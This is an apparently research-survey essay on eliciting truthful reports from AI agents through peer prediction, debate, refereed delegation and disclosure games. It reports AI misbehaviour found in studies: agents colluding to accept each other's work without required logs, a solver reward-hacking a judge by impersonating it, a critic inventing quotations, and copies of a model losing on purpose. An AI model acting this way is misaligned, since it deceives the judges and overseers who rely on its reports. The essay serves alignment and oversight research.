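Some protocols place the provers so far apart that each must answer before any signal could travel between them. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* describes such protocols for three-colouring, in which each prover sends only two three-valued symbols. These short replies take almost no time to send, so the provers can be fairly close together. Language models are far too slow for this. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so two models that each take a second to reply would have to be separated by most of the distance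 from the Earth to the Moon. An examiner therefore has to keep AI agents apart through access control, and has to consider everything they can both write to. The coding agents that coordinated through locks and notes in a shared repository, for instance, did not need a chat channel.

### Questions with no answer key

In the colouring test, the verifier checks both that the agents agree and that linked nodes have different colours. If two agents report whether a restaurant is good, their agreement may be the only thing to check. Peer prediction methods are meant for this situation. They score an agent's report by how it relates to other agents' reports, in the hope that honest work will score highest.

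*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives numbers that fit this example. Two reporters visit each restaurant separately. Both have a good meal 40% of the time, both have a bad one 30% of the time, and their experiences differ the remaining 30% of the time. The simplest rule pays each reporter 1 whenever their reports match.

Under this rule, honesty is an equilibrium. After a good meal, a reporter knows there is a 73% chance that the other reporter's meal was good too, and after a bad meal, a 67% chance that the other's was also bad. If the other reporter is honest, telling the truth is therefore the best reply, and it earns an average of 0.70 per restaurant. But if both reporters always say "good", even about restaurants where they haven't eaten, they match every time and earn 1.00.

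A better rule, which Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 and Shnayder and colleagues extended, penalizes agreement that doesn't depend on the restaurant being judged. It compares one reporter's verdict on a second restaurant with the other's verdict on a third, and subtracts 1 if they match. Honest reporters each say "good" 55% of the time and "bad" 45%, so their verdicts on different restaurants match by chance with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. Honest reporting now earns 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average, while always saying "good" earns 1 − 1 = 0.

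| What both reporters do | Simple agreement | Agreement minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Say "good" for bad and "bad" for good | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Go by whether the sign is red, as half of them are | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The penalty works only if the reporters have at least three similar tasks between them, in a random order, and don't know which task will earn the reward. It can also fail when there are more than two possible reports. If agents grade essays from 1 to 5, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 2 knows that the other may well have given it a 1, so both can gain by reporting the same grade for 1s and 2s. Shnayder and colleagues studied 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given each other. The condition that the simple penalty rule needs held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades,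 and for none with more. Their own rule also works in the other cases, but whoever runs it must know which grades tend to occur together, or estimate this from a large number of tasks.

According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), the original peer-prediction method required the designer to know in advance how the agents' observations are correlated, while another approach gets this information from the agents.

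The penalty does not stop reporters from swapping the two labels, as the third row of the table shows. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of rules, some relabelling of this kind always scores at least as well as telling the truth. Swapping is probably a minor worry, since it takes coordination and earns nothing extra.

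The last row shows a more serious problem. The colour of a restaurant's sign takes no effort to observe and looks the same to both reporters, but it has nothing to do with the food. Reports based on it pay more than twice as much as honest ones. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that if a rule uses only the agents' reports and the designer doesn't know how their observations are distributed, it can't guarantee that honest effort will always be the best-paid equilibrium. Keeping the agents apart doesn't help much, because they can all see the sign. Copies of one AI model seem especially likely to pick the same shortcut, such as preferring the longer of two answers, without discussing it.

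Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of reports against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. Checked agents earn more for agreeing with the evaluator, and everyone else gets a flat payment. An agent then has a reason to be honest whatever the other agents do. Gao and colleagues also prove that, for all the applicable peer-prediction rules they knew of, adding peer prediction for the unchecked reports increases the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. A principal who can obtain a few trusted checks should probably start with those.

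*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. A small model, the "expert", estimates how likely another model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a third model's answer. The third model is scored by how much its answer improves the estimate, so nobody has to know the correct answer. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it to favour high-scoring answers. It recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Weak experts often worked better than strong ones, perhaps because an expert that can't solve a problem depends more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer lowers the third model's score more.

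Their theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not collusion. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging, because mathematics, where the scores did track accuracy, usually has an answer key already.

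### When the channel is too narrow for the evidence

Keeping agents apart works when the examiner can do the checking. If the agents have to check each other's work, they need a channel wide enough for the evidence. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang studied what happens when the channel is too narrow for the evidence. Cahyono describes their set-up in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) and uses it for further experiments.

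In Cahyono's version, two agents each test a different piece of code for bugs, and then each decides whether to accept the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, the record of everything it did. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject every time. However, the agents earn points for accepting correct work and rejecting incorrect work, and because the work is usually correct, accepting usually earns points.

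Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues tested ten models and found that both agents accepted anyway at some point in 94% of runs. In some runs one agent quietly relaxed the rule for itself, and in others the agents made an explicit deal. In Cahyono's own experiments, one agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

Cahyono then tried to break the habit. He saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where a pair had accepted each other's work twice, and restarted each history with one thing changed. These are the shares of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

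| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each improper acceptance costs 10 points, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A fresh agent replaces one of the pair, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| A fresh agent replaces one of the pair, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
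| Both agents lose their memory, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After one agent was replaced, the pair never both accepted, but only because the newcomer always rejected. The agent that stayed still accepted 56 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted either, so the habit seems to have started with the reward and persisted through memory.

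Finally, Cahyono repaired the channel by telling the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faulty work for one agent to review. Agents with the habit accepted it in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, and agents with no memory never accepted it. The agents didn't need a penalty or a monitor to start using the evidence. But Cahyono didn't send the same faulty work through the narrow channel for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment how many bad approvals the repair prevented.

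"Collusion" may also be too strong a word for what these agents did. In smaller tests with GPT-6-Luna, when an auditor asked agents whether their partner had sent the full log, they said in all 60 cases that it had not. They also accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of wrong work when the partner admitted that some of its tests had failed. This looks more like a lowered standard of evidence than an agreement to hide mistakes. It is still dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes its work is fine would send the same confident summary.

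A channel lets agents share hard evidence if it has room for something like a complete log, in which a failed test would show up. If it only has room for messages like "all tests passed, please accept", which the sender can write whether or not the tests passed, the agents can agree on a policy of accepting but can't find out whether they should accept.

How much room a channel needs depends on what counts as proof. In another small test, Cahyono kept the 200-character limit but changed the rule so that an agent could accept if its partner quoted the last line of its test output word for word. Agents with the habit quoted the line in 55 of 60 cases and never accepted without it. The quoted line fits within the limit, but an agent could make one up, and its partner can't check it against the original output. It would be safer for the program that runs the tests to send the line directly.

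## Can two opposed agents bring out the truth for a judge?

Suppose an arbitrator that knows little about servers has to set a fair price for a used one. The seller and the buyer both know this server well and can prove what they know with receipts and test reports. The arbitrator starts at the usual price of 1,000 and adjusts it for every fact either side proves. The seller proves that the disks are new, which adds 100, and the buyer proves that a fan is failing, which takes off 150. The arbitrator arrives at 950, the price it would have set if it had known everything itself.

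If the arbitrator had heard only from the seller, the price would have been 1,100. Whenever one party had a reason to hide a fact, the other had a reason to prove it, so the arbitrator didn't need to be clever or suspicious.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied decisions like this one, in which the parties can withhold facts but can't forge them. They found that competition is not generally enough to inform a judge who is naive or knows little about the subject, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as a requirement that, whatever the facts are, some party wants the judge to know them. Competition can also work if the judge wants what is best for the parties, because any worse decision leaves at least one of them with something to gain by speaking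 up. A sophisticated judge who knows what each party wants may not need a second party, since it can treat a party's silence as a sign that the facts are unfavorable to that party.

The condition fails when both parties want to hide the same thing. Suppose the server still holds a hospital's patient records, and the arbitrator would stop the sale if it found out. The seller wants the money and the buyer wants the server, so neither mentions the records.

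### Narrowing a dispute to one entry

An arbitrator can read a receipt, but the evidence in a dispute between AI agents may be far too long to read. Suppose agents A and B have both added up a ledger of 1,024 entries. A says the total is 50,000, and B says it is 50,007. The judge is willing to look up only one entry:

1. Each agent gives the judge a subtotal for each half of the ledger. The judge checks that each agent's two subtotals add up to the total it claimed.
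2. Because the agents' totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge keeps a half on which they disagree and ignores the other.
3. The judge repeats this with the 512 entries that remain, then with 256, and so on. After ten rounds there is one entry left. A says it is 41, B says it is 48, and the judge looks it up.

If B is honest, all of its subtotals are correct, so A's figure is false for every half that the judge keeps. A eventually has to defend a false value for a single entry. The judge does 20 additions and looks up one number, while adding up the ledger would take 1,023 additions. A ledger of about a million entries would need only ten more rounds.

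The judge relies on at least one agent being honest. If A and B have both made mistakes, looking up one entry can show that A was wrong there, but not that B's total is right.

This method comes from refereed delegation, which Canetti and colleagues set out in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers, and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. If two servers disagree, they compare the state of the computation at the halfway point and keep halving the disputed part until it is a single step, which the client can run itself. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the use of competing provers back to work by Feige and colleagues in the 1980s. It also notes that one of Canetti and colleagues' protocols is now used commercially to give competing agents a reason to be truthful.

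### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar contest for questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. In the paper's example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

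The judge in this example hears about passports but not about beaches or the weather. A full comparison would branch into many arguments, each with its own counterarguments, but a debate follows only one branch, much as the judge of the ledger follows one half. The hope is that two strong opponents will pick the branch that matters, so that its winner probably has the better case overall. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

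With a single agent, the judge can confirm only the answers that it can check directly, which correspond to NP. Irving and colleagues showed that two debaters let a quick judge settle any question in PSPACE, if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length. A single prover facing random questions can also achieve this, but the proof requires turning the question into polynomials, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether a contract is fair. In a debate, the judge only has to be right about the last statement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies how far a single prover can get on questions like the contract example. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge needs to read very few bits of a debate, even for complex tasks.

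The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. They also ran a small experiment in which two agents revealed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a program that had to recognise the digit. With six pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them, so the experiment was closer to the seller and buyer producing receipts than to an argument in words.

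### Lies that neither side can find

B could expose A's false total because B could add up any part of the ledger. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions and the honest side often had no such ability. Dishonest debaters could build what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side knows how to find.

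A simple example uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Both agents know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but A claims that it is. A divides the range below the number's square root into ten intervals, each equally likely to hold a factor, and makes a separate claim that each one holds none. B knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but can't identify it without making progress on factoring the number, which is infeasible. If B guesses, it has a one in ten chance of being right. If A then divides the chosen interval into ten more and B guesses again, the chance that both guesses are right is one in a hundred.

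In this case B could explain the quick test, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to cause trouble in practice. The physics arguments were harder. A dishonest debater would pick a plausible subclaim that supported the false answer and had about an even chance of being true, then defend it with another subclaim of the same sort, and so on. Honest arguments were also long. Whether the argument was honest or dishonest, the debater making it said that the steps were sound, and the opponent said that there was probably a mistake somewhere. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

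Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered one way around this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The honest debater then does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge examines a fixed number of steps however long the argument is. For a long contract, a person might read only a few sentences. But the debaters still have to write out the whole argument, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can be infeasible even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

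*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that B only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. A must then pick a claim that B has misjudged and say whether B's estimate is too high or too low. In the factoring example, B gives each interval a 10% chance of containing the factor. A can only guess too, so it probably picks an interval with no factor, where B is off by only 10 percentage points. If A divides that interval again, B's error shrinks to about one point. A's reward is proportional to B's error, so A gains very little from a flaw that it can't find itself. In the last round, a human judgement replaces B's estimates.

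Under these rules, an honest B can beat a dishonest A on average, with computing power not too much greater than A's. An honest A can also win if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and has a stable argument. An argument is stable if a small chance of error in each supporting claim can cause only a modestly larger chance of error in the conclusion. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the conclusion is at most four times as likely to be wrong as a typical supporting study. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, the conclusion can be up to 1,000 times as likely to be wrong as a typical step. If each step had a 0.1% chance of error and no two errors ever occurred together, the conclusion would be certain to be false.

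The protocol rejects a true answer if it has no stable argument. This is safer than accepting a false one, but the guarantee for honest answers is also weak, because A's guaranteed reward is divided by the stability multiple at each level of subclaims. With a multiple of 4 and five levels, it could be as low as 1/4,096, while the last round alone is worth up to 1. That may be too small a signal to train on. The first version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the paper's authors have since found and fixed.

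### Do judges get more answers right?

In experiments before 2025, debate mainly helped when the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results when only the debaters could read the story that the questions were about. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from showing the judge the right passage.

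Newer experiments ask whether debate can also correct what people already believe. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is as likely to be false as true. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics in science and technology, set things up so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief, and gave each judge one debate or consultation. These are the shares of correct answers before and after:

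| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

An opposing agent seems to protect people from being talked out of the truth. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the true answer gave it up about half the time when a lone adviser argued for a false one. But the advantage of debate over a lone adviser was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and only 4.7 for sceptics, a gain that could be due to chance. The judges in Carro and colleagues' debates improved a lot but ended up only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%,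 but their own statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

AI judges gave mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Larger panels of AI judges didn't help significantly. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

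*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary so much. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to how well it handled correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five model pairings, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the solver. In the other two, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither change was significant.

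In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge at this. Those judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so for tasks like these, one independent review by a capable critic may help the judge about as much as a full debate while using less computation.

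### What happens when agents learn to persuade

The agents in those experiments had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to win debates about difficult maths problems. The model learned to play both a solver and a critic who argued that the solver was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange, and its verdicts were the reward. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with no critic.

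The lone solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver that faced a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the lone solver and 77.3% for one trained with an answer key. The solver with a critic also stayed near its peak, which probably matters more than its two-point gain over the lone solver, because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key.

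The critic also learned tricks. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its step-by-step reasoning, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. In another test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and it improved only slowly, so being right gave it little advantage in persuading this judge. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will produce agents that exploit the judge unless the designers restrict what the agents can do.

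Human judges are also susceptible to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate between two AI agents about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side accused the real culprit in half of the manipulated debates and an innocent suspect in the rest. None of the four devices had a significant effect by itself. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so average rhetoric might have less effect. The effects might also partly cancel out if both sides used these devices.

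### Questions of value

The ledger dispute ends with an entry that the judge can look up. A debate about whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali can settle the passport question, but it may come down to whether mountains are better than beaches. This is fine if the judge is the one going, because the judge's preference is the answer. But the judge might instead have to decide for a whole city whether to build a park or more homes. Opposed agents can still expose false figures about rents, but the disagreement that remains may have no correct answer, in which case the more persuasive agent wins.

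Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they warn that on subjective questions AI judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what developers would have to assume and what research is still needed before they could rely on debate to make a system safe.

### Debaters who stop opposing each other

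Debaters may also fail to disagree. Carro and colleagues had to instruct theirs to stick to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise move towards a shared position and state it in different words. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Rewarding each side for defeating the other keeps them opposed, but it also discourages them from agreeing when they should.

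This reward may not be enough if the debaters share a goal outside the debate. Two copies of one model might both aim to get the judge to accept a particular false answer, just as the seller and buyer of the server both aimed to hide the patient records. One copy could then argue for the true answer and lose on purpose.

*Dave* (2024), a design for settling disputes about computations, deals with a version of this trick. In the ledger dispute, an accomplice of A could claim the correct total of 50,007, deliberately give a false subtotal, and lose. The judge would then wrongly reject 50,007. *Dave* prevents this by making each party commit to the whole history of its computation before the dispute starts, using a short code derived from every step. The judge checks each later statement against that code. An accomplice that commits to the correct history can no longer lose on purpose by itself.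 One that commits to a false history will still lose, but the judge won't confuse it with an honest agent, whose code is different.

Committing to an argument in English is harder, because the debaters make up most of it as they go. Barnes and Christiano use a similar method called cross-examination. They save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and let its opponent question the copy later. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. This makes it harder for a debater to change its story, but a debater that is trying to lose can still leave out its best argument.

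## What can be believed when interests differ and checking is limited?

In a debate, the judge has a second agent that may object. Often, though, only one agent knows the facts, and the receiver must decide how much to believe. Suppose agent A works for a cloud provider and has measured the share θ of a server cluster that agent B's program will need next month, where every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. B chooses what share to reserve, which we call a. B wants a to equal θ, because too little capacity slows the program and too much wastes money. A wants B to reserve slightly more, θ + b, where the bias b measures how far their interests differ. B's loss is (a − θ)² and A's is (a − θ − b)².

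Let b be 0.1. If B believed A's figures, A would report 0.6 when θ was 0.5. B could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then A would add 0.2. When θ is 0.5, A will want to send whatever message gets B to reserve 0.6, so A's messages can't reveal θ exactly.

### Why vague messages can be honest

A can still say something credible if it is vague enough. Suppose A says "low" when θ is below some cut-off t and "high" when it is above. B's best reply is the middle of the range that each message covers, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". For A to have no reason to lie, it must be indifferent between the two messages when θ is exactly t. Its ideal reservation, t + b, must then lie halfway between B's two replies:

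t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and B reserves 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When θ is 0.3, A would like B to reserve 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. When θ is 0.2, A's ideal is 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so A says "low". When θ is 0.4, A's ideal is 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so A says "high". A tells the truth every time, even if it has no preference for honesty and faces no penalty for lying.

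A third message would not work. The same indifference condition applies at every cut-off, so each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. With three ranges, the second would have to be longer than 0.4 and the third longer than 0.8, which together exceed the total length of 1.

A larger bias lowers the cut-off. At b = 1/4 the cut-off reaches 0, so A never says "low", and at this bias or any larger one A's messages convey nothing.

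| Bias b | Most messages that can carry different meanings |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under fairly general conditions every equilibrium of such a game divides the possible facts into ranges like these. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

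The sender is worse off from this too. B's average squared error is 0.083 if it learns nothing and 0.031 with the two messages. A's average loss is always B's plus b², so it is 0.041 with the two messages. If A could prove the exact value of θ, its loss would fall to 0.01. A biased agent can therefore have good reason to want its principal to pay for a means of proof.

### Babbling

There is always another equilibrium, in which B ignores A and reserves 0.5 whatever it hears. A then has no reason to choose its words with care, so they carry no information and B is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this babbling, and it exists even when the two agents want exactly the same thing.

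Some theory suggests that agents with a small enough bias will do better than this. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) describes a result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. Suppose that A has a tiny chance of simply reporting θ, that B has a tiny chance of simply believing the report, and that higher values of θ lead to higher reports and higher reservations. Then only the equilibrium with the most messages survives in the cluster example. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) reaches a similar conclusion when misreporting slightly reduces the sender's payoff.

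*Noisy talk* shows that a small amount of random error in the channel can also make communication in this game more useful, at almost every level of bias. Suppose b is 1/4, so that ordinary messages convey nothing, and the channel randomly replaces one message in six with "low". B knows that "low" may be an error, so it reserves 0.3 after hearing it, more than it would if the message were reliable. This makes A more willing to say "low", which it does whenever θ is below 0.2. After "high", B reserves 0.6. B's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.063.

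A can also be credible about a matter on which it has no bias. Suppose A sells two services, B will buy at most one, and A earns the same commission on either. A wants a sale but doesn't care which service B buys, so B can believe A about which is better. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, this message raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the buyer better off. But Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust. If one service paid A a slightly higher commission, and B didn't know which, A would probably recommend that service even if the other were better.

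### What language models do in this game

In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), eight language models played the sender in the game with θ and b. Across 39,569 messages, they mostly gave precise reports rather than vague ones, stating θ plus their bias, as A did at first when it turned 0.5 into 0.6. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the models were told to be honest or to maximise their own payoff.

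A receiver that knows this habit can subtract b and recover the truth. The messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers benefit from this as long as the models continue to behave this way. Once B subtracts the bias, however, A could gain by exaggerating more, and a principal could instruct or train it to do so.

The experiment gave the models no reason to be vaguer. The receiver was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to each model's messages afterwards, so it would have corrected for any constant exaggeration. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99% of messages, and the other four almost never did. But the hint increased the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results don't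 show what these models would do when vagueness would benefit the sender.

### When silence is bad news

Hard evidence differs from an unsupported claim because the sender can't produce it for something false. Suppose A sells a code-review service and holds a signed report of its score on a standard test. Scores run from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and B pays whatever it expects the score to be. A wants the highest price whatever its score, so B learns nothing from an unsupported claim about the score. But A can also show the report or withhold it.

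If B assumed that a silent seller was average and paid it 50, every seller with a score above 50 would show its report. The remaining silent sellers would average 25, so B would lower its price for them to 25, and those with scores above 25 would then show their reports. B would lower the price again to 12.5, and so on, until only a seller with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by showing its report. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a similar example in which students choose whether to reveal their grades.

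This can work even if B doesn't trust A and their interests are far apart. But B has to know that the report exists, A has to be able to show it with little effort, and B has to draw the right conclusion if A doesn't show it.

Suppose that showing a report costs 10. A seller with a score of 20 then nets 10 by showing it. Sellers with scores below 20 average 10, so B also pays 10 to any seller that doesn't disclose. Sellers with scores above 20 therefore disclose, and the rest don't. The average price across all sellers is still 50, but 80% of them have paid 10 to prove their scores. Smith notes that a seller would be better off if it could commit in advance never to disclose.

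A disclosure cost doesn't always stop the unravelling. If showing the report cost a fifth of the score instead of a flat 10, sellers who could get more than the price for silence would keep disclosing until all of them had done so. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, call it a common mistake to think that costs necessarily lead to withholding. Full disclosure can also survive a fixed cost if very bad outcomes are common enough, because buyers would then think very poorly of a silent seller.

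Dye found a different failure in 1985, which occurs when some senders have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Suppose one seller in nine never took the test. Sellers with scores below 25 can then hide among the untested. A third of the silent sellers are untested and average 50, while the rest have bad scores and average 12.5. The average for all silent sellers is therefore 25, so a seller with a score just under 25 does better by pretending to have no report. Bertomeu and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of costly evidence, in which the cost is zero for some senders and infinite for others, and only the sender knows which.

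AI agents can often use this excuse. An agent that says it kept no log may be telling the truth, since MCP has no mandatory audit trail. If a platform automatically recorded every agent's test results, B would know that a silent agent was withholding its results, even if B never read most of the records.

Evidence can also go stale. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), each sender has an accurate observation of a changing quantity and can prove the observation's age. If the quantity tends to return to its average, a 31-day-old observation is worth almost as much as a 30-day-old one, so hardly anyone would pay to prove that theirs was the fresher of the two. If proof then has any cost, however small, senders with fresh observations certify them and senders with old ones stay silent.

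People don't always read silence correctly either. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly expected this, so it made sense for them to withhold bad news.

### Spending a limited number of checks

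Most real messages mix claims the receiver could check with claims it couldn't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies such messages with a game called MixTalk. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and chooses which to make claims about. Each claim reduces the sender's payoff. The sender also writes a short supporting statement, such as a cover letter. The receiver can make only two to eight checks, depending on the version of the game, and each check reduces its payoff. Some checks are unreliable. The receiver then estimates every fact, including the ones the sender left out.

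The sender gains from accurate estimates of some facts and from high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of its claims, it loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. The researchers presented the game in three settings: job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car listings. Five models played both roles against one another. These are their average payoffs over the small and large versions, on a scale from −1 to 1:

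| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill at sending and skill at receiving are "largely inverse". Kimi and Gemini fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini was poor at both, and the pattern disappears when it is included. Five models are too few to settle the question.

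As a receiver, GPT-4.1 mini estimated the facts about as accurately as the other models, but it spent two to four times as much on checks, which greatly reduced its score. As a sender, it left out about half of the facts, weighted by importance, and never made a false claim, yet it earned only 0.06 less than the best senders. Kimi did well in the small version by inventing and exaggerating freely, but it did less well in the large version because receivers caught its inventions more often.

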